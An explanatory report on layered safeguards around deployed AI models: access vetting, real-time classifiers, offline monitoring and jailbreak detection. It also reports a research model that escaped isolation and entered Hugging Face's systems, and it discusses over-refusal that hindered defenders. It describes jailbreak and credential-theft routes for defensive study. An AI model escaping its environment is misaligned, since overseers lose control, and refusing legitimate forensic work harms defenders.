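# Layered safeguards for deployed AI models: access controls, real-time classifiers, asynchronous monitoring and jailbreak detection

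## What a layered safety stack is and what it protects against

A safety stack is the set of safeguards a company puts around a large language model it offers to the public. The company checks who may use the model and for what, filters questions and answers in real time, reviews conversations afterwards, and keeps a procedure for responding when someone gets past these safeguards. Companies build safety stacks because a model that can help a student with microbiology or an engineer with network security can also help someone spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers.

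Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a plan for such a stack in October 2024 and deployed a version of it in May 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its measures against misuse in cybersecurity a "layered safety stack". It acknowledges that no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely hampering people who use the model for defence.

### The path of a request

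A user types a question into a chat window, or a customer's software sends one through the provider's programming interface (API). The provider first checks which account sent the question and what that account may do. A filter then scores the question. The model writes its answer in short fragments of text (tokens), and a second filter can check them as they appear. In the October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) records on its safety policy web page, this output filter updates its score as the tokens appear instead of waiting for the whole answer, which keeps the delay small for ordinary users. If neither filter's score crosses the blocking threshold, the user gets the answer within seconds.

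If the provider keeps a record of an exchange (one request and its answer), slower and more capable models can check it again later, alone or with the rest of the conversation, and pass anything suspicious to a human reviewer. Engineers use the findings to retrain the filters.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. For years this was the main defence, and it still stops many people who simply ask. Its weakness is that the attacker is talking to the system that decides whether to refuse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a jailbreak as a prompting technique that in effect persuades the model to disregard its constraints. An attacker can easily keep trying, and a refusal on its own alerts nobody at the company. Once one person finds a jailbreak, thousands of others can copy it without being skilled themselves. Anthropic's *AI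 Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that many highly effective jailbreaks were already public and got around the refusals of most models that had no further protection.

Separate filters are also easier to change than a model's trained refusals, which are normally the same for every customer. A provider can retrain a filter in days, and can switch it off for one vetted laboratory while leaving it on for everyone else.

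### Terms for judging a safeguard

A hypothetical school runs an AI homework tutor that may give hints but never finished answers. If a pupil finds a wording that makes the tutor give the answer to one sum, that wording is a *jailbreak*. If the same wording works on nearly every sum in the book, it is a *universal jailbreak*. The school responds by adding a *classifier*, a separate program that reads each exchange and labels it "hint" or "finished answer".

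The school needs two numbers to judge how well the classifier works. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags. If it blocks 5 of 1,000 harmless exchanges, the rate is 0.5%. *Recall* is the share of real violations that it catches, so catching 90 of 100 gives a recall of 90%. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually raises both, so either number is of little use without the other.

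The two rates also apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier catches nine of the ten dangerous exchanges but also flags about a thousand innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A filter that blocks immediately would interrupt about a thousand innocent users, while a later review would require a person or a model to read about a thousand harmless conversations.

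Safeguards also differ in their *unit of observation*, which is what they judge at one time: an exchange, a conversation, an account, or a group of linked accounts. For example, a pupil might ask a teacher for hints that, over a week, add up to the complete exam paper. Each question on its own is only a request for a hint, so the teacher would have to read the week's questions together to notice, and better recall on single questions would not help.

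### Preventing an answer and discovering it afterwards

*Defence in depth*, an idea much older than AI, means using several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. It helps only to the extent that the layers fail on different cases, so two filters with the same training data and the same blind spot are not much better than one.

The layers of a model's safety stack differ most in when they act. Access controls, refusal training and real-time classifiers can prevent a harmful answer. Asynchronous monitoring, which Anthropic usually calls offline monitoring, and after-the-fact jailbreak detection can only discover a harmful answer once it has gone out, which can help prevent later ones. According to Anthropic, offline monitors perform better than real-time filters because they have fewer limits on time and computing power, but they don't let the company intervene immediately.

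Anthropic's plan named four layers, and the table sets out what each can and cannot do.

| Layer | When it acts | What it judges | What it can do | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Before use, and again when the provider reviews an exemption | A customer: legitimacy, purpose, security practices, past compliance | Grant, narrow or withdraw access and exemptions | What an approved customer, or a thief with that customer's key, will ask later |
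| Real-time classifiers | While the question arrives and the answer grows | Usually one exchange | Block the request or the answer | Harm that emerges only across many exchanges; attacks unlike those in the training data |
| Asynchronous monitoring | After the user has the answer | Stored exchanges and conversations | Analyse in depth, alert human reviewers, count what the classifiers missed | Anything the provider has not kept |
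| Post-hoc jailbreak detection | Once a jailbreak has worked | A method of attack, known from monitoring or from outside reports | Retrain classifiers, tighten the model's instructions, call in human reviewers | Jailbreaks that nobody reports and no monitor flags |

The last column matters most for the stack as a whole. Another layer can close some of the gaps it lists. For example, monitoring can detect an approved customer who turns to forbidden work. Other gaps remain even when the layers are combined. If a customer has a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider discards questions and answers after processing them, the later layers have no data to analyze. And if every layer examines only single exchanges or single conversations, they may all miss a project that someone spreads thinly over two months.

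### The attacker in Anthropic's threat model

How serious those gaps are depends on whom the stack has to stop. Anthropic addressed this with its AI Safety Levels (ASL), which matched protections to how dangerous a model's abilities were. The third level, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had such abilities, though it had not confirmed that it did.

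The attacker in Anthropic's report is a non-expert with perhaps an undergraduate science degree and weeks or months to spend. Anthropic based this profile on consultations with the advisory firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and on a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The experts said the work demands a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and has many bottlenecks. A beginner would get stuck repeatedly and come back for help each time, so Anthropic assumes the attacker would make dozens of queries over a long period.

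Under this assumption, a single leaked fact hardly matters, and Anthropic says its measures do not aim to withhold single pieces of commonly available information, such as a chemical formula. An attacker who needs dozens of good answers needs a jailbreak that works across most questions in the field and leaves the model's competence largely intact, since vague or wrong answers are of little use to a beginner who cannot recognize them. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak" and notes that both properties come in degrees.

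The report lists seven ways in which such an attacker might get help. Anthropic regards the first as by far the most important, which is using a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. The attacker might also discover a jailbreak alone, buy one on a black market, or abuse a trusted customer's exemption. Alternatively, the attacker might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or get an unprotected copy spread by another thief. Finally, the attacker might ask only questions that look benign and assemble the answers. Anthropic calls this unlikely because its classifiers aim to block such attempts. The report gives this route only one sentence, which is too little because it is the only route that needs no jailbreak, theft or false identity.

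Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's expectation that a public, highly effective universal jailbreak would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. That would seriously hinder someone who needs steady help over two months, but someone who can get everything in one evening would only have a short wait. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might extract a good plan in a brief session and then carry it out alone, and it had no confident view of how likely this was. It provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, while arguing that the safeguards reduce the risk from them too. The one-in-five-to-ten figure is a judgement about the future, though Anthropic could base it on results from red-teaming, in which people it had invited tried to break the system.

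Some layers depend more on the threat model than others. A real-time classifier is useful against both quick and patient attackers, but a monitor that finds a jailbreak on the fifth day is useful only if the attacker still needs more access. Anthropic lists the length of access an attacker would need among the assumptions it has to keep checking. That seems right, because it is an empirical question and more capable models could well shorten the time.

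### The safeguards and the standard behind them

Against this attacker the May 2025 report names six safeguards, on top of refusal training:

- real-time classifiers on questions and answers, at first only for biological weapons;
- offline monitoring with stronger classifiers, to find jailbreaks in real traffic and measure how often they occur;
- access controls, meaning manual vetting of customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block;
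- a bug bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks;
- threat intelligence from outside firms, which watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys;
- rapid response, ranging from adjustments to the classifiers within one to ten days to new defences that may take weeks or months.

These are the four layers of the 2024 plan, grouped slightly differently. The bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response together serve as post-hoc jailbreak detection, and two of the three rely on people outside the company.

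These measures had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The standard set seven criteria, none with a numerical threshold: threat modelling, defence in depth, red-teaming, rapid remediation, monitoring, rules for trusted users, and coverage of models that run in other companies' environments. Anthropic argued that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence, and interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It conceded that the standard could be read more strictly, as requiring it to guard against every path or to stop every attempt on the known ones. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose the less strict reading and then judged that it had met it. That reading is defensible, since no filter stops everything, but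 it means that "robust" in this document describes safeguards that make misuse considerably harder than before.

### What replaced the ASL-3 standard

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the standard, in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on 2 December. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer organises its requirements by safety level. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

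In its new policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first generation. It will also continue its access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence and security measures against model theft. The policy's summary of these protections does not mention offline monitoring by name, but a Risk Report that Anthropic issued under the policy still lists it among the ASL-3 mitigations. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, the protections must be at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses.

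Under the industry recommendation, a developer should instead make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. This will probably require restricting the model's behaviour or detecting violations quickly, along with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and lastingly defeat these safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the known kinds of weapon but does not guarantee it. It says it has not bound itself to the recommendations as a whole because careless developers would set the pace of development if careful ones stopped.

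The policy relies more on disclosure, in place of a standard to pass before release. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and their effectiveness, and must then either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it. One of these reports, from August 2026, disclosed that conversations with contractors had run for eleven months without the biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. However good the classifiers were, they could not protect traffic that never passed through them, and red-teaming the public product would not have revealed the gap.

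### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's comparable overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is also based on defence in depth, but it covers a model from training to public release and addresses danger from the model's own conduct as well as from its users. It followed an incident in July in which a research model escaped its isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before release to outside users.

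A Japanese account of the overview, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four protections: alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. After public release, it relies less on isolation and more on alignment, classifiers and investigations after the fact.

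OpenAI has counterparts to most of Anthropic's four layers. Its programmes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, are access controls. The clearest difference is in what the asynchronous monitoring examines. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or illicit copying of its models, and that it sees the ability to gather evidence across several accounts as an advantage of monitoring after the fact. Anthropic's 2024 plan describes its asynchronous layer as a closer reading of the model's answers and does not mention linking accounts.

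OpenAI also ranks the layers differently for different harms. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before release against influence operations and other large-scale manipulation. This is plausible, since a propaganda campaign can consist of posts that are each unremarkable. For biological weapons, where a few good answers might do lasting damage, both companies run a classifier before the user receives an answer.

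## Access controls: deciding who may use which model

In access control, a provider judges a person or organisation before there is any request or response to read. A content filter checks the text, usually without considering who sent it. For example, a bank's own testers and a gang planning to rob the bank could both ask for a program that exploits a flaw in its login page. A filter that reads only the request must either refuse the testers or help the gang. The provider needs to know something about the sender to tell them apart.

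Anthropic puts most security work in this category. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, but that vetted professionals can apply to have the blocking reduced. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and approved for the same work by the afternoon, after Anthropic learned who was asking.

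### From a paid account to a closed list

The lightest checks are based on a user's plan and location. Anthropic's verification programme excludes free-plan users, and OpenAI's equivalent requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI does not offer its programme in every region, and Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that connect from unsupported places. These checks mostly deter casual abuse, since a new email address and another payment card are easy to get.

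Identity verification ties the account to a legal person. Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. OpenAI uses the verification company Persona and combines an ID check with know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients, and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* An ID doesn't show what someone wants the model for, so both companies ask about that separately.

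A provider can also restrict access to a whole model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to the partners in its Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of partners at about 40. Anthropic later put it at roughly 50, and added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In November OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers, because of concern that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026).

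This is the strictest form of access control, because an outsider has no public version to jailbreak and must gain access through a customer. It has tended not to last: by October, six months after the first Mythos release, individual researchers could apply to Anthropic for newer Mythos models.

More often, a provider offers the model to everyone and loosens the filters for selected customers. Most of the published rules concern these vetted exemptions. A decision to ban a user usually rests on what reviewers found in the user's conversations, but the access layer has to enforce it.

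### How a customer gets an exemption

In its 2025 ASL-3 report, Anthropic briefly describes how it vets customers for exemptions from its biological classifiers. Its staff check legitimacy, compliance and information security, but the report gives no thresholds and no number of exempt customers. Anthropic also argues that exemptions reduce the incentive to search for jailbreaks. A virologist who can get permission has little reason to spend weeks trying to break the filter, and skilled people with honest motives are the most likely to succeed at it.

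The rules for cybersecurity are far more detailed. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing and an older exemption scheme into one programme with three tiers. The table summarises the conditions set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
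|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| People covered | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
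| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of a security programme or of testing credentials | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

When a small penetration-testing firm wants the middle tier, an administrator applies once for the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number. An established firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also show public information about its services and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic wants evidence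 it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

The firm must also attest to its own security measures, including background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and login methods that resist phishing. So Anthropic checks the firm's legitimacy against outside records but relies on the firm's own account of much of its information security. Software enforces some of the rules. For example, if a customer exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose the exemption until it is back under the limit.

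Even then, the approval covers only independent bug hunting and work on the firm's own systems. Testing for clients, which is presumably the firm's whole business, needs a second approval, with a target turnaround of about a week. Clients may then receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This restriction makes sense because Anthropic has vetted the firm but not its clients.

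Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier, and Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into that tier. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. The exemption covers only cybersecurity, so an approved bank tester who asks about pathogens is subject to the same biological filters as everyone else.

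### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as code review and malware analysis, and individuals aged 18 or over may apply. Daybreak Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research, and is generally available only to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company fills in an intake form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires Red and a separate approval. The answers and attestations on the form become part of the customer's contract with OpenAI, so a false statement is a breach of contract as well as grounds for refusal.

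Approval doesn't take effect until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, a user signed in through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. These steps keep the exemption away from employees and customer-facing products that don't need it.

OpenAI also measured how much each tier unlocks, using an internal test of advanced requests such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only through Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

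The small difference between 1.5% and 2.0% shows that the model's own training caused nearly all the refusals on requests of this kind. Removing a filter does not undo trained refusals, so OpenAI had to build a second model and control access to it. The test is weak evidence about everyday defensive work, where Blue may help much more, and a high completion rate is desirable only if the people asking have a right to the answers.

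The boundary between the tiers also changes as models improve. By late November, OpenAI gave Blue customers reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but kept the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra unless they had Red. A defender approved for Blue therefore has to choose between the newest model and the one that refuses less.

### What takes the place of the filter

Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard allowed exemptions only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and it suggested vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and a plan for incidents. The cyber programme follows the same pattern. Participants must let Anthropic retain data, with some exceptions, so that it can look for misuse. By default, people review the alerts that Anthropic's automated systems raise. The programme is largely unavailable through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support that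 human review.

An exemption therefore replaces prevention with detection, and whether that is "equivalent" assurance depends on how well the vetting worked. But both companies keep some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic warns them that permitted work may still be blocked, and OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute their requests.

### Stolen credentials

If a thief copies an access key from an approved security firm, the provider still knows that the account belongs to a vetted customer and what that customer is allowed to do, but it no longer knows who is using the account. A vetted customer's key is also more valuable to a thief because it carries the customer's exemption. According to the ASL-3 report, this route is unlikely to succeed because Anthropic monitors trusted customers' use, sets security requirements for them, and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys.

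The 2026 rules are meant to make stolen keys useless quickly. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access works only with keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will not work with those either. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn such keys off. Anthropic recommends that software instead prove its identity through the customer's systems, without carrying a long-lived secret. By default, OpenAI accepts programmatic requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list.

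A seven-day limit helps more against attackers who need access for longer than a week. The novice in Anthropic's biological threat model needs help for weeks or months and would have to steal one key after another, while an intruder who wants a single working exploit may need only an evening.

OpenAI's individual users must register a physical security key, from which a thief cannot copy the login secret. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Someone who loses every login method needs a saved recovery key and must wait 48 hours, and support staff cannot bypass the process. This prevents a thief from persuading support staff to reset an account, but it may also lock an honest user out permanently. None of these measures helps much if the thief controls an employee's computer while the employee is logged in. The requests then come from the right device and address, so only their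 content or pattern could reveal the thief.

### An honest user whose purpose changes

A tester at an electricity company might get access in October for legitimate work, then begin probing a former employer's systems in January. Everything the provider checked, including the tester's name, job and certificates, would still be true. The provider would know the tester's purpose only from a description someone wrote on an application form months earlier.

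Both programmes limit users to systems they own or have permission to test, but a conversation cannot prove that they have permission. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and has to rely on that confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help keep an AI agent on task, but a dishonest researcher can include systems they have no permission to test.

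The access conditions that are easy to recheck have little to do with a user's purpose. For example, OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval when a paid plan lapses or a hardware key is removed from the account. When access is granted to an organisation, the provider may know even less about a user's purpose because it may never have assessed that person. Anthropic's Defense Access applies to every user in an organisation on the Team plan, while higher tiers admit only members of the team named in the application.

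In this case, the access layer still provides a verified name or a responsible organisation, which may deter some people and gives investigators somewhere to start. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but it relies on monitoring to detect that activity.

### A banned user who returns

A provider that bans someone keeps the identifiers from the old account, but if the person opens an ordinary account with a new email address and card, the provider may find no match and treat them as a new customer. Identity checks make this harder. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations using its API in 2025, it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. This slows down a person who opens many accounts, but it does not stop someone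 who uses a friend's ID.

Returning to a vetted tier is much harder. To get Red Team Access through a shell company, a banned user would need a year-old registration, certified testers and a believable client history, all under names that match the evidence. Bans are therefore more effective for more permissive models. This is appropriate, because a banned user who returns to a general model still faces the full filters.

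A provider's access controls can't reach users who host their own models. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, an essay on the blog of Cisco's security group Talos, writes that state-sponsored groups banned from the leading companies' services moved their work to models they host themselves.

### The complaint from security professionals

Bianco's main complaint is that restrictions hinder defenders while criminals avoid them. A security team that uses a commercial model can lose time whenever a filter mistakes the study of an attack for an attack. Criminals can choose a freely downloadable "open-weight" model that seldom refuses, or strip the safety training out of one. Bianco's best example is the July breach of Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI research model. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, its usual commercial model refused the forensic request. Switching to the open-weight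 GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response, and Bianco points out that most organisations could not have switched at short notice.

Many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The companies reply that tighter safeguards for the public allow them to give vetted defenders more access. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* promises "safeguards that rise with capability" and faster routes for legitimate users. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false alarms. Reuters reports that defenders admitted to Anthropic's Glasswing program found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic considers it an undercount. This is good evidence that access helps defenders, but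 it does not measure how many attackers the restrictions held back.

Approval can be quick. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a coding session in September in which the safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and a weaker model took over. Van de Meer went through the approval process the same day. That account and the one in AppSec Santa predate the three-tier programme, and people who were approved quickly may be more inclined to write about it.

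In the OpenAI forum post *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reported that they lost access in July 2026 only because their paid plan had lapsed, that they then got stuck in the verification process, and that support staff said they could not override the result. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed the affected Blue users' access and asked them to reapply. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its programme page that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days.

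Few figures show how many people are given access. Axios reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic's model was going to about 40 organisations. Those numbers reflect a real difference in approach, but OpenAI's were only planned. Neither company's current programme page gives a total or a rejection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the vetting is selective or mostly a formality.

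The complaint is most convincing about emergencies. Even a two-day target is too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in, so the exemption mainly helps those who applied beforehand and whose administrator turned it on. Large security teams can plan for this, but a small firm may not learn that it needs approval until the model refuses a request.

The comparison with criminals is less clear because it depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. Bianco argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, restricting commercial models denies criminals little, but defenders who prepare also lose little when refused, because they can use the same open models. If the gap is still large, a refusal hurts defenders more, but the restrictions also keep something valuable from attackers.

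## Real-time classifiers: judging an exchange before the answer arrives

Once a provider has admitted a user, a real-time classifier checks what the user asks and what the model answers. The classifier is usually a smaller language model than the one it guards. Developers train it only to estimate how likely an exchange is to contain forbidden help.

Anthropic has published the most detail about how such classifiers work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor. Nearly all of these researchers worked at Anthropic, so most of the evidence comes from the company that built the systems, although many of the people who attacked the systems came from outside.

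### From a list of rules to a trained classifier

Developers begin with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Including permitted content is essential for limiting wrongful refusals, because without it a classifier could learn to flag anything that mentions chemicals.

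A language model then turns the list into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It wrote questions for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The team could therefore build a large set of labelled examples without having to find real people trying to make weapons.

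Attackers rarely phrase their questions as plainly as these examples. The team therefore translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping each label because rewording a forbidden question doesn't make it acceptable. They also had a model invent new attacks, including some that span several turns of conversation, and added ordinary harmless material from outside contractors.

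The main practical advantage is that the provider can change the rules quickly. To cover another kind of weapon, it edits the list of rules, generates new training examples and retrains the classifier. It can do the same after someone finds a jailbreak.

### The running score

The first generation used two classifiers. The input classifier scored the whole question. After each token, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and if that probability crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

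Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a user asks about a restricted chemical. The answer opens with the compound's history, and the score stays near 0.05. A sentence about suppliers raises it to 0.4. The first words of a purification method raise it to 0.8, and the system stops the answer. The user keeps the earlier sentences, because the provider can't take back text already on the screen.

Training such a classifier is harder than training one that reads finished answers. Each example has a single label *y* for the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), but the classifier must make a prediction *p*ₜ at every token *t*. The training therefore minimises the sum of the errors at all positions:

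loss = Σₜ error(*y*, *p*ₜ) + λ × (next-token loss)

The last term, weighted by the constant λ, is the ordinary penalty for wrongly predicting the next word, and it keeps the training stable. During training, the team also gradually replaced the score at each position with the highest score up to that position. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

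The software around a classifier also matters. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer, so an attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Recall, wrongful refusals and cost

A classifier with high recall can also refuse many harmless requests from ordinary users. Sharma and colleagues tuned Anthropic's first prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

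A better classifier can raise recall without adding refusals. Sharma and colleagues tried classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Adding training data and rewriting the examples in more varied ways generally helped too. The provider prepares the data once, whereas a larger classifier uses more computing power on every exchange.

Larger classifiers are also slower. If the output classifier can't keep pace with the model, the provider must either hold back text until the classifier has scored it, which users notice, or release unchecked text, which defeats the classifier's purpose. An output classifier as large as the model it guards would also need roughly as much computing per token as that model.

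In practice, developers fix two of the three quantities and improve the third. For the deployable version of the first generation, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, and capped the false-positive rate. The filters could add no more than 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Subject to this cap and two looser ones, the team chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks.

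### How the first generation performed

The 2025 study tested the prototype with human attackers and the cheaper version with automated attacks, so its two best-known results describe different systems.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one method that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what an unguarded model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. Across all their reports combined, the most successful participant got answers to six questions in detail similar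 to the unguarded model's.

Sharma and colleagues thought that even these partial successes were overstated. In many of the highest-scoring reports, the attackers had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had elicited an answer so long that some of it matched the grading checklist. The test showed that classifiers can withstand months of skilled attack, but the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate no provider could accept.

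The automated test used the Haiku-based classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons only. The team assembled 5,681 jailbreak attempts from techniques kept out of the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system with classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and needed 23.7% more computing.

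The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 of them. The increase was more noticeable among chemistry questions, so it would affect students and chemists more than other users. It also resulted from guarding against just one kind of weapon. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader constitution from the human test, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

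Another comparison measured each safeguard's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human test. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many participants had already changed what they were asking to get past the filters.

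In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get its model to answer eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got answers to all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers, presumably from this challenge, since the invited testers had found none.

About 1% of these participants succeeded, which is a good result for a filter that anyone could try to break. But fifty hours is little more than a working week, and the attacker in Anthropic's threat model has weeks or months. That attacker is probably less skilled at jailbreaking than the four who succeeded, but needs only one of them to publish a method.

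### Specialised filters and general-purpose models

A provider could avoid most of this training by asking a capable general-purpose model whether each exchange breaks the rules. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is larger than the Haiku model they used for their own classifiers. They gave it plain instructions, asked it to reason step by step, or showed it 32 examples from their training data.

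The specialised classifiers did better than all three versions on every measure, stopping the most jailbreaks, adding the fewest refusals and costing the least to run. The lower cost is unsurprising because a large model that reasons before it answers is expensive. The other two results suggest that training on many examples near the boundary helps a classifier more than general ability does.

This comparison comes from one company, used a general-purpose model from 2024, and didn't include filters that other developers had trained for other kinds of content. A filter trained on insults and violent threats might do much worse on chemistry than a general model would. General ability also still matters, because in the tests with five sizes of classifier, the larger models caught more with the same training. The best classifier would therefore be both large and specialised, if the provider could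 afford to run it on every exchange.

### Judging the answer together with its question

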